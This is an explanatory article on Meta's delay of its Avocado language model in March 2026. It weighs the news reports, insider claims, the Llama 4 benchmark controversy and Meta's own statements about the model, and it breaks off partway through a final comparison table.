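# Meta's delay of its Avocado AI model in March 2026

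## Meta's AI models before Avocado

Avocado was Meta's internal code name for the large language model it developed to succeed its Llama 4 models. On 12 March 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed the release from March to at least May because the model trailed its rivals in internal tests. Meta released it on 8 April as Muse Spark.

That date comes from Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Some later accounts instead give July 2026, when version 1.1 came out. Fortune (2026) reported that version 1.1 followed the first Muse Spark by three months.

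Delays are common in the AI industry, but Avocado's made news because Llama 4 had disappointed a year earlier, Meta had never released its largest version, and the company had since spent billions on new staff who were expected to do better.

### How developers build and test a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model often has hundreds of billions of them.

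Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model predicts the next token in a body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to its announcement of the models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Engineers measure the effort as compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). For the largest Llama 4 model, Meta used 32,000 graphics processors, each performing 390 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10²⁴ operations a day in total. Because pretraining takes so much compute, companies are reluctant to start again when a large model disappoints.

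Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes attempts like the better-graded ones more likely. Meta found that too much supervised fine-tuning beforehand restricted the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, so it removed more than half of its fine-tuning examples as too easy. Because post-training affects the result, a strong base model can still become a mediocre product, and a comparison between base models does not establish how the finished models will compare.

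Reinforcement learning also gave rise to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

Distillation transfers ability from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that actually came next (the hard target). The teacher gives the student a probability for every possible next token (the soft target), which carries far more information per example. The student usually minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, λ·L(hard) + (1 − λ)·L(soft), and Meta varied the weighting during training.

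Companies then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctoral-level science questions. Companies publish their scores at launch, and outside firms combine several benchmarks into one figure, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. These scores are less reliable than they look. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory. The marking method can also change a score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the smaller Llama 4 model rose from 36 to 43 points, with no change to the model, when Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

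Before a release, developers also run these tests privately on unfinished versions of their own model and on rivals' models, which they can access through a paid software interface called an API. The results show managers roughly how the model would rank if it were released that week. Outsiders don't see the results unless someone discloses them, and the comparison becomes outdated when a rival releases a new model. A poor private result still has some credibility, because a company has very little reason to understate its model's performance in internal meetings, though it has a strong incentive to exaggerate it in a launch announcement.

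How much outsiders can check a model after its release depends on how it is released. Meta had published its earlier models as open-weight models, which anyone could download for free, run on their own equipment and modify (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and testers get only the access the maker grants. Muse Spark is closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) pointed out this reversal of policy on the day of release.

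### Llama 4 and its benchmark scores

Meta announced three Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and released two of them.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released, open-weight |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released, open-weight |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Preview only, still in training |

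The gap between active and total parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. In Maverick, each token passes through one shared block of parameters and one of 128 specialised blocks. The model therefore uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, which makes it cheaper to run.

Meta had announced its Llama 4 models as the best in their class, but Kahn writes that critics widely panned Llama 4 as a dud. The first outside measurements were more favorable, giving Maverick, one of the models, a respectable mid-table result. It scored 49 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little behind OpenAI's GPT-4o (50) and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (53). Maverick cost up to ten times less than GPT-4o.

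Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, but both Scout and Maverick did poorly in a test at 120,000 tokens by Fiction.live, a site that tests whether models can follow a complicated story. Maverick answered 28.1 percent of the questions correctly and Scout 15.6 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven early impressions to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. That can explain some poor early results, but hardly a gap of sixty points. Neither model was a reasoning model, at a time when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one.

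The lasting damage came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard also called LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 percent of the time. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417 for Maverick, and its announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The released Maverick was open-weight, so testers could compare it with the version on the leaderboard, and they found that Meta had not published the model that earned the score.

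LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental version wrote longer answers with heavier formatting and many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth after a correction for style, and by 12 April the standard Maverick ranked 32nd. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

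In Meta's defence, LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry as one, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. LMArena changed its policies afterwards, which suggests that the old ones did not clearly rule out such entries. Rank 32 also exaggerates the model's weakness, since many models were within a few points of each other and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older and less capable systems. But a reader of the launch announcement would have taken 1417 as the score of the model on offer, when it was the customised version's score.

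Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million Arena votes on 243 models and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this conflict. The Arena's organisers rejected the study's framing and replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. That reply does not fit well with Maverick's score of 1417, which came from a version Meta did not release.

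A more serious accusation, that Meta trained Llama 4 on the test questions themselves, remains unproven, and Al-Dahle denied it outright. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ...", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported in January 2026. LeCun worked in Meta's research arm and was not one of the people who ran the tests, and he was leaving the company. His remarks extend the accusation of picking variants beyond a single leaderboard, but they do not address whether Meta trained on test questions. A year after Llama 4, Kahn still made his verdict on Muse Spark depend on whether independent experts could confirm Meta's figures.

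### Behemoth

Meta intended Behemoth to be its flagship model. In April 2025 it called Behemoth one of the smartest language models in the world and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta had already used Behemoth to train Maverick through distillation.

In mid-May the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Behemoth's release had slipped again. According to Durán, in *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*, Meta had first planned internally to release the model in April, to coincide with its AI conference for developers, then in June, and now in autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and people inside the company doubted whether the advance over earlier versions justified a release. Meta declined to comment. It had never publicly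 committed to a date, as Nusca (2025) also notes in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*.

Meta's April announcement lends the Journal's story some support. Meta said that post-training a model with two trillion parameters was a significant challenge and that the team had to overhaul its methods, discard 95 percent of the fine-tuning data and rebuild its reinforcement learning software. Meta presented this work as successful, but the Journal's sources said it was not.

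Meta had not released Behemoth by the end of autumn. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a January 2026 survey of the public record, lists Scout and Maverick as released and Behemoth only as a preview. Lockwood writes in public notes on the Llama 4 models that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

The Behemoth reports resemble those about Avocado ten months later. In both cases, unnamed insiders said that an internal release date had slipped and that the model fell short in the company's own view. Behemoth's history is a reason to take such reports seriously, since the insiders turned out to be too optimistic, if anything. However, the reported doubt about Behemoth was whether it improved enough on Meta's earlier models, while the March 2026 account said Avocado had done so but fell short of competitors' models.

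### The Scale AI deal and Meta Superintelligence Labs

The Journal reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the failure to make progress on Behemoth. LeCun told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that after the benchmark affair the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

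The replacement began on 12 June 2025, when Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, valuing the company at over $29 billion. Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, sources say* (2025) ranked the deal as Meta's second-largest. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) noted that the stake carries no votes. Scale remained an independent company, but Meta did gain its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who had co-founded Scale in 2016 at the age of 19.

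Scale supplied human labour for AI development. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, describes how its workers first drew boxes around pedestrians in street photographs for self-driving cars, and later refined training data and tested performance for the makers of language models. Wang therefore knew a good deal about what the leading laboratories wanted from their data. But Scale did not build language models itself, and Wang had never led the development of a model of this class.

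On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, that all of Meta's work on AI models would move into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Superintelligence" here means AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. The memo introduced eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google. Going by its short descriptions, six had helped to build OpenAI's reasoning models, a type of model that Llama 4 lacked.

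Zuckerberg also said he was looking forward to Llama 4.1 and 4.2, neither of which Meta released. He said a small new group would begin work on successors to Llama, which he expected to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". That meant matching the best models by about the middle of 2026, which is a fair standard for Avocado because Meta's chief executive set it himself.

In August Wang split the division into four groups. He led the new TBD Lab, short for "to be determined", which later built Avocado. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes the lab's task as training and scaling Meta's largest models. FAIR, Meta's long-standing research arm, stayed under Rob Fergus and LeCun. Friedman's group put the models into consumer products, and a fourth group ran the data centres and chips. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*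 that Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, became the division's chief scientist. Daniel Newman, an analyst Goldman interviewed, expected the new team to need "a period of acclimation" before it produced more competitive models.

Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division in October. In November the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and found a startup, as Smith (2025) summarised in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*. His departure probably had more to do with Meta's focus on language models in general than with Avocado. He had argued in public for years that such models "basically cannot" reason, plan or understand the physical world, except superficially, and Meta had now staked its AI plans on them.

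In March 2026, the month the delay was reported, Meta set up another unit, for applied AI engineering, under Maher Saba. The unit was to work alongside Wang's division to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for the models, but Saba reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets, though Meta could have wanted better data without having lost faith in Wang's division.

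Meta built Avocado as a new model rather than a revision of Llama. In its April announcement, Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining process, including the model's design and the selection of its data, which puts the start in July 2025, the month after Zuckerberg's memo. When the New York Times published its report, the new team had been working for about eight months and had not yet released a model.

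## What unnamed insiders told reporters

Before April 2026, most of what the public knew about Avocado came from unnamed people who talked to reporters. Five news organisations published such accounts between December 2025 and March 2026, with release dates for the model ranging from the end of 2025 to June 2026.

### The reports of December 2025

People with knowledge of the matter told CNBC for *From Llamas to Avocados* (9 December 2025) that many within Meta had expected the model before the end of 2025, but that the company now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. CNBC did not say how many sources it had, and they were not authorized to discuss the subject. They said the model was "wrestling with" training-related performance tests meant to ensure it was well received at release. A Meta spokesperson denied any meaningful change in timing.

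How much these people could know about the schedule depends on where they worked. According to CNBC, members of TBD Lab, which was building Avocado, did not use Workplace, the internal social network on which Meta's staff share their work. The lab sat near Zuckerberg's office and ran like a separate startup. Most of Meta's employees would therefore have had little first-hand information about the model, and an expectation among "many" of them could equally have come from an official target or from office talk. The remark about performance tests is more specific and probably came from someone closer to the lab.

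A day later, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025) cited people familiar with the matter who expected Avocado to appear "sometime next spring", perhaps as a closed model. Only a March release would fit both this account and CNBC's first-quarter date. Spring lasts until June, so Bloomberg's sources may already have had a later date in mind than CNBC's.

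Bloomberg's sources also said that TBD Lab was training the model by distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. All three are open-weight, so Meta's engineers could read their next-token probabilities directly, whereas the maker of a closed model usually lets customers see little more than the finished text. These probabilities are easy to use only if the teacher and student models divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies rarely do. Developers often avoid this problem by having the teacher write out answers and training the student on them as ordinary text. The sources' description would fit either method.

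Meta had already used distillation to train Maverick from Behemoth. Using rivals' models as teachers was a bigger step, and it suggests that Meta had no good enough teacher of its own after Behemoth failed. It doesn't explain why Avocado later trailed Gemini 3.0, because a student can outperform its teachers when distillation is only one part of its training. But Gemma and gpt-oss are smaller models that Google and OpenAI give away alongside their closed flagship models, so distilling from them could not by itself have brought Avocado up to the flagships' level.

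The use of Qwen drew the most comment. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado, a closed model* pointed out that it clashed with Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship. Gao and Chen noted in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* that Qwen had long tried to catch up with Llama, and that the positions now seemed reversed. It remained unclear which version of Qwen the lab had used. Gao and Chen also mistakenly wrote that Meta had drawn on OpenAI's "proprietary systems", though gpt-oss is open-weight. The mistake matters because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use the output of its closed models to develop competing ones.

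The Wall Street Journal got the planned release date from a better-placed source, though indirectly. On Thursday 18 December, Wang and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, held an internal question-and-answer session. Wang told staff that Meta planned to release both Avocado and Mango, a model for images and video, in the first half of 2026, according to the summary of the Journal's report in The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. Gülen (2025) reports that people who attended the session passed on the details. The attendees were unnamed, but they were repeating what the head of the lab had told a room full of colleagues, any of whom could have contradicted an inaccurate version. A release in May or June would still have fallen within the period Wang gave.

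Wang also said that Avocado was meant to excel at programming, but three months later coding was named among the areas in which the model trailed.

### The New York Times report of 12 March

Eli Tan's report in the New York Times, which relied on three people with knowledge of the matter, was the first to say how Avocado compared with other companies' models. In passages that Gruber (2026) quoted the next day on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, they said that the model had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta had therefore postponed the release from March to at least May. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* puts the original date in mid-March.

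Two of the three people said Avocado did better than Meta's previous model and Gemini 2.5, which Google released in March 2025, but not as well as Gemini 3.0, released in November 2025.

The ranking suggests that Avocado performed at a level Google had passed between four and twelve months earlier. If the gap was close to four months, Avocado nearly matched Gemini 3.0, and if it was close to twelve, Avocado was barely better than a year-old model. Without scores, nobody outside Meta could tell which was closer to the truth. A reader commenting under Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* noted that Gemini 3.1 was already widely available, so Avocado was somewhat further behind Google's best model than the ranking implied.

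The quoted passages include no version names for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. CNBC had reported in December that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November and that OpenAI had just updated GPT-5. If Meta had had a model at Avocado's reported level ready in October 2025, it would have beaten Google's best at the time. By March 2026 it was behind, and it would fall further behind with each rival release unless Meta improved it.

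Beating the previous model did not show much. Techzine's *Meta considers Gemini license after disappointment with its own AI* identifies that model as Llama 4, which, according to Wagner and Griffin, had disappointed even Zuckerberg. Beating Gemini 2.5 was more significant, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had been far ahead of Llama 4 in the test of long stories. If the two sources were right, Meta's new team had caught up considerably in eight months.

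Techzine's account of the report also attributes the trouble to post-training, which turned out to be more complicated than expected after Meta finished pretraining Avocado at the end of 2025. If that is correct, two extra months could plausibly make a difference, because weak post-training is easier to fix than a weak base model. Reasoning and coding are also the skills that reinforcement learning improves most readily, because a program can grade the attempts. Writing is harder to improve this way because a person or another model has to judge each text.

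According to the passages of Tan's report posted on Slashdot, AI experts told the Times that models take time to improve and that Meta could still catch up. The Decoder reports that Meta was already planning a successor, code-named Watermelon.

### The talks about licensing Gemini

In the claim that attracted the most attention, the sources said that leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run the company's AI products but had not reached a decision. According to Techzine, these were the products on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

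Oreskovic (2026), in *After spending $14 billion to build an AI super team*, found the idea of Zuckerberg asking Google for permission "almost impossible to imagine", because the two companies compete in advertising, online video and smart glasses as well as in AI. Oreskovic also noted that the Times left unclear whether Meta's executives had only talked among themselves or had approached Google. Oreskovic thought the report damning either way, but an approach to Google would be much stronger evidence that the executives had lost confidence in Avocado, because it would have meant admitting the shortfall to a competitor. Managers with a late product routinely discuss alternatives among themselves, and doing so commits them to nothing.

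Gruber took the licensing talks as a sign that Avocado "might be a bust" and that Meta might be a year or more from a competitive model of its own. He argued that Meta had no reason to license a rival's model if it really expected to release Avocado in May, only two months away.

This argument has some merit, because negotiating a licence with Google and fitting Gemini into products with billions of users would take time and effort that a two-month gap hardly justifies. However, the sources said "at least May", which leaves the latest date open. A manager who feared a further slip could sensibly look for a stopgap, and the word "temporarily" suggests that this was the purpose. In that case, the talks show that Meta's leaders were unsure of the May date, but not that anyone in the company expected to wait a year. Meta released Avocado on 8 April, less than four weeks after Gruber wrote.

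Using an outside model would also have been less strange for Meta than the headlines made it appear. CNBC had reported in December that Vibes, the feed of AI-generated videos that Meta launched in September 2025, ran on models from Black Forest Labs and Midjourney. Apple, another of Google's largest rivals, had already announced that it would use Gemini for Siri, as Oreskovic mentions. The Gemini talks were remarkable because Meta had spent so heavily to avoid depending on anyone else for its language models.

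### Reuters finds a source of its own

Reuters covered the Times report twice on 12 March, and the two versions differ in what they add to the evidence. In the first, *Meta delays rollout of new AI model, NYT reports*, Rajan (2026) repeated the new date and the number of sources and stated that Reuters "could not immediately verify" the report. News agencies use this wording when they relay another outlet's exclusive before their own reporters have confirmed it. It casts no particular doubt on the story, but it means that the first version was not independent evidence.

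The longer version, by Rajan, Nair and Paul, did contain new evidence. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Avocado's performance "currently" fell between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and that this had delayed the launch until May or June. This person confirmed the Times's account of the ranking, the delay and the link between them, and added a latest month for the launch, where the Times had given only an earliest one. The word "currently" also implies that the ranking still held in mid-March. In the quoted passages, the Times's sources mentioned internal tests but did not say when Meta ran them.

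### Where the accounts agree and conflict

| Date | Report | Sources | Expected release | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | CNBC | People with knowledge of the matter, number not given | First quarter of 2026; many staff had expected the end of 2025 | Performance testing connected with training |
| 10 December 2025 | Wagner and Griffin, for Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter, number not given | Spring 2026 | – |
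| 18 December 2025 (date of the staff session) | Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder | People who heard Wang address staff | First half of 2026 | – |
| 12 March 2026 | New York Times | Three people with knowledge of the matter | At least May, instead of March | Results behind leading rivals in internal tests |
| 12 March 2026 | Rajan and colleagues, for Reuters | One person familiar with the matter | May or June | Performance between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 |

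All three December accounts are compatible with a plan to release Avocado in March, and the Times's sources later said Meta had given up on a March release. CNBC's sources in December and the Times's in March both linked the timing to the model's performance. The Times and Reuters agree completely on the ranking.

The accounts disagree about whether Meta had planned to release Avocado in 2025. If it had, the move from March to May was the second postponement. CNBC's sources said the plan was "now" the first quarter, which suggests an earlier target, and eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* concluded the next day that the timeline appeared to have slipped. Meta's denial suggests otherwise, as does the short time available. The new team had started only in July 2025, so a release by December would have left it under six months for the whole job. According to Techzine, pretraining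 alone lasted until the end of the year.

The evidence better supports one delay from a real March target than two delays. Several sources treated March as Meta's plan, while the only evidence for a 2025 date is that "many within the company" expected one, and most of those people had no direct knowledge of the lab's work. Even a June release would have fit the timeline Wang gave staff. A single delay makes the March news less serious, because a two-month slip is ordinary for a large model, while two slips in four months would have looked much more like Behemoth.

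### What the sources could and could not establish

Insiders are most reliable on facts that many colleagues know and that are hard to misunderstand, such as a release date. When a company delays a major product, its engineers, product managers, lawyers and press officers all have to know. The report that Meta postponed Avocado from March to May is therefore fairly reliable. The Times attributed it to three people, and Reuters to one.

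The person who spoke to Reuters may have been one of the Times's three sources, since reporters at different outlets often cultivate the same people. The two reports therefore draw on three or four people in total, two or three of whom support the ranking. The Reuters source's "May or June" differs slightly from the Times's "at least May", which may hint at a separate source, but one person could easily have used both phrases.

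Even if the insiders were all different people, they may not have judged the model's quality independently, since they may all have seen the same chart in the same meeting. Their agreement would then be good evidence that the chart existed and showed Avocado between the two Gemini models, but no evidence that the tests behind it were sound. Checking that would have required different tests, which nobody outside Meta could run in March.

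Neither the Times nor Reuters reported which tests Meta ran, when it ran them, which version of Avocado it tested or what the scores were. Each omission makes the ranking harder to interpret.

Without the names of the tests, readers can't tell how demanding they were or how Meta weighted reasoning, coding and writing to produce a single ranking. Avocado might have matched Gemini 3.0 in one area and been far behind in another. Rankings of writing are especially uncertain because they depend on the judges' taste.

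Scores would have shown the size of the gap between Avocado and Gemini 3.0. Artificial Analysis once raised a Llama 4 model's result by seven points by accepting answers in a different format. A change of that kind could erase a gap of two or three points, but not one of twenty.

The version matters because a model changes from week to week during post-training. Developers regularly save copies, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint can be much better at mathematics or coding than one from a month before. Google also releases models of different sizes under the same version number, and the smaller ones score lower, so "better than Gemini 2.5" is a stronger claim if it refers to the largest model.

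A result from January would have been weak evidence about the model Meta had in March. The Reuters source said "currently", which makes an outdated result less likely but does not rule it out, because the source may not have known that engineers had since obtained a newer one.

The sources' explanation for the delay deserves somewhat less confidence than the delay itself. Many people see a schedule, but only a few executives decide to change it, and they may have several reasons. Poor test results are a plausible main reason, and every source who gave a reason mentioned performance. But less senior people may have known about the results and the new date and inferred that one caused the other. The licensing talks are even harder to check. Because Meta's leaders had decided nothing, the absence of a contract with Google would not show whether they had discussed one.

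The insiders may have had their own motives for talking. Techzine mentions disputes inside the company during the work on Avocado. Wang had clashed with Cox and with Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, over the role of AI in Meta's advertising business, and managers disagreed about whether to publish the model's weights. An opponent of Wang in such a dispute could have wanted to make his lab look bad. A supporter could also have had a motive, since a model is more likely to impress if the public expects it to be mediocre. The insiders' willingness to share bad news about their own employer is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be in a company without factions, though none of this shows that anyone misled the Times.

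The ranking is more believable because it is mixed. The sources said Avocado had beaten Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0, as one would expect from people describing what they had seen. People who wanted only to damage or protect the project would probably have mentioned just the results that suited them.

### How the claim changed in retelling

Many readers learned of the Times report second-hand, and some later versions altered it. On 2 April, three weeks after the report, The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026) stated that the model was falling short of both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in internal tests. The Times's sources had said Avocado beat Gemini 2.5.

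The error probably came from a misreading of Reuters, whose "May or June" The Next Web also repeats. Reuters had written that Avocado's performance "falls between" the two Gemini models. A hurried writer could easily have confused this with the statement that Avocado had "fallen short" of its rivals, and concluded that it fell short of both. The Next Web also says Meta considered using Gemini to power Avocado itself, although the sources had described Gemini as a temporary substitute in Meta's products.

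PetaPixel's *Meta’s New AI Image Model Doing Badly in Testing, Report Says* (2026) contains other errors. It describes Avocado as an image and video generator, apparently a confusion with Mango, and gives the earliest release as July instead of May.

The change in The Next Web's version is the more serious one because it removes the limit on how far Avocado trailed Google. In the original account, Avocado was at most about a year behind. If it had lost to Gemini 2.5, it would have been more than a year behind, by an unknown amount, and Meta's new team would have had very little to show for its first eight months.

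## What Meta said and wrote before the release

Meta never announced a release date for Avocado. Its executives and spokespeople commented on its AI work several times between December 2025 and March 2026, but only in general terms. The most specific claims about the model's quality came from an internal memo that leaked in February.

### Public statements from December to March

A spokesperson told CNBC in December that Meta's "model training efforts" were "going according to plan" and had seen "no meaningful timing changes". The spokesperson was talking about training, although CNBC's sources had been talking about the release. A company can train a model on schedule and still release it late, because safety tests and building it into products also take time. The phrase "no meaningful timing changes" could also allow for a delay of a few weeks.

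The statement may still have been literally true. If Meta had been aiming for March all along, nothing had changed. The statement is also consistent with the period Wang gave staff nine days later, which ran to the end of June.

On 21 January 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told reporters at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Meta Superintelligence Labs had delivered its first high-profile models internally that month. *Meta Celebrates New Pre-Release AI Model Delivered Internally* (Dastin, 2026) quotes him calling them "very good" after "basically six months" of work. Bosworth also said the technology was unfinished, with "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" before Meta's staff or consumers could use a model.

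Bosworth made that last remark about AI development in general, and he did not say which models the lab had delivered. Avocado was almost certainly one of them, since the leaked memo, written the day before, said the model had finished pretraining. If so, Bosworth was calling a base model, or something close to it, "very good."

Dastin's article also shows how the first-quarter date came to look official. In the text, Dastin attributes the date to media reports from December, but the summary at the top says without attribution that Avocado "is slated for a Q1 launch". Because the story was about Meta's technology chief, a reader who saw only the summary could easily have assumed that Meta had set the date.

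A week later, on 28 January, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would start shipping new models "over the coming months" (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He expected the first models to be "good" but thought it more important that they would show "the rapid trajectory that we're on". After that, he expected Meta to "steadily push the frontier over the course of the year".

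Zuckerberg apologised to one analyst for answers that might be "somewhat unfulfilling". Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan later asked about the lab's progress and "the path to a frontier model this year". Zuckerberg replied that some early indicators looked positive but that he had nothing "particularly concrete to share". He said the first releases would be about showing a trajectory "rather than being a single moment in time".

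This forecast was more modest than Zuckerberg's earlier one. In June 2025 he had told staff that he expected to reach the frontier within about a year, but in January 2026 he promised investors only that the first models would be good. The Times, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, described him as "tempering expectations" for Avocado. A former Meta AI employee later complained to the Financial Times that Wang, Zuckerberg and the TBD Lab had "set a pretty low bar" for the model, both inside and outside the company, according to the paper's June 2026 article *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*.

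Zuckerberg may have lowered expectations because he had seen disappointing results. But Meta had only recently finished pretraining, so he probably did not yet have the comparison that reporters described in March. He also had good reason to be careful whatever the results were, because Meta had advertised Llama 4 as the best in its class and suffered for it. His forecast was also hard to disprove because it described a trajectory, which can't be judged from one model. Investors would have to wait for later versions of Muse Spark.

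On 12 March, when the Times reported the delay, Meta sent the same two-sentence statement to several news organisations. The first sentence repeated Zuckerberg's forecast but changed "first models" to "our next model" and dropped "I expect", which turned an expectation into a promise that the model would be good. The second sentence was new: "We're excited for people to see what we've been cooking very soon."

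Meta released the model 27 days later, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identified it as Avocado. "Very soon" was therefore more accurate than "at least May". The spokesperson may have known that an April release was possible, but press officers use "very soon" freely, and "what we've been cooking" could have meant a preview or a different model.

### The Fu memo

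The technology news site The Information revealed the memo on 4 February in an exclusive, *Meta Memo*. Megan Fu, a product manager at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had written it on 20 January. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's next-generation AI model Avocado has completed pre-training* (2026) and Upadhyay's *Meta's Avocado AI Model Reportedly Outperforming Rivals Even Before Launch* both give that date. Fu was therefore describing the model as it stood seven weeks before the Times's report.

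The memo went to "some employees", according to Wallstreetcn. It is unclear which ones, and this affects how far to trust the memo. Engineers in TBD Lab could have checked Fu's claims against the test results and would have noticed an exaggeration. Product teams elsewhere in Meta could not have checked them, and a product manager writing to those teams would have wanted them to be keen to use the new model. The memo is better evidence than an advertisement because Fu wrote it for colleagues, but it is a favourable account by someone whose division built the model.

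Fu reported that Avocado had finished pretraining. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) dates this to the end of December, about three weeks before the memo. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, Fu then made three claims about Avocado's quality.

The first claim was that Avocado was Meta's most capable base model to date. This is easy to believe, but it is little indication of Meta's position in the industry because it compares Avocado only with Meta's own Llama models, including Behemoth, which Meta had never thought good enough to release.

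Fu also wrote that Avocado outperformed the best freely available base models. The comparison is fair because none of these models had been post-trained, but it leaves out the strongest competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not let outsiders use the base versions of their flagship models, so Meta could not have tested Avocado against them. Some makers of open-weight models also publish only the post-trained version. Avocado could have beaten every base model Meta could download and still have been well behind Gemini 3.0's base model.

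The third claim was the boldest. Fu said that Avocado could already compete with leading finished models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance, before any post-training. To "compete" is less than to win, and none of the published accounts gives a score or names a rival. (The Decoder's summary also reports large gains in computing efficiency over Maverick and Behemoth, but those concern how much compute Meta needed, not how good the model was.)

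The claim is plausible because of how engineers test base models. They usually show the model a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one, and it continues the pattern by supplying an answer. For a multiple-choice question, they can check which option the model assigns the highest probability. These methods work well for facts, short translations and questions about a picture, and a model gains most of its knowledge and languages during pretraining. A strong base model can therefore score close to a finished one on such tests.

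The same methods work badly for long tasks. To fix a bug in a large program, a model has to follow instructions, plan, try something and correct its mistakes, and it learns most of this in post-training. Fu may have left out reasoning and coding because a base model could not be tested fairly on them, or because Avocado's early results on them were poor.

### Whether the memo contradicts the March report

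In February, Fu's memo made Avocado look like a comeback for Meta. Five weeks later, the Times's sources said it trailed its rivals. Fu and the sources could both be right, because they were describing different comparisons.

| | Fu's memo | The Times's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 January 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Version of Avocado | Base model | Not stated, but probably a later, partly post-trained one |
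| Compared with | The best freely available base models, and leading finished models | Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Areas | Knowledge, visual perception, languages | Reasoning, coding, writing |
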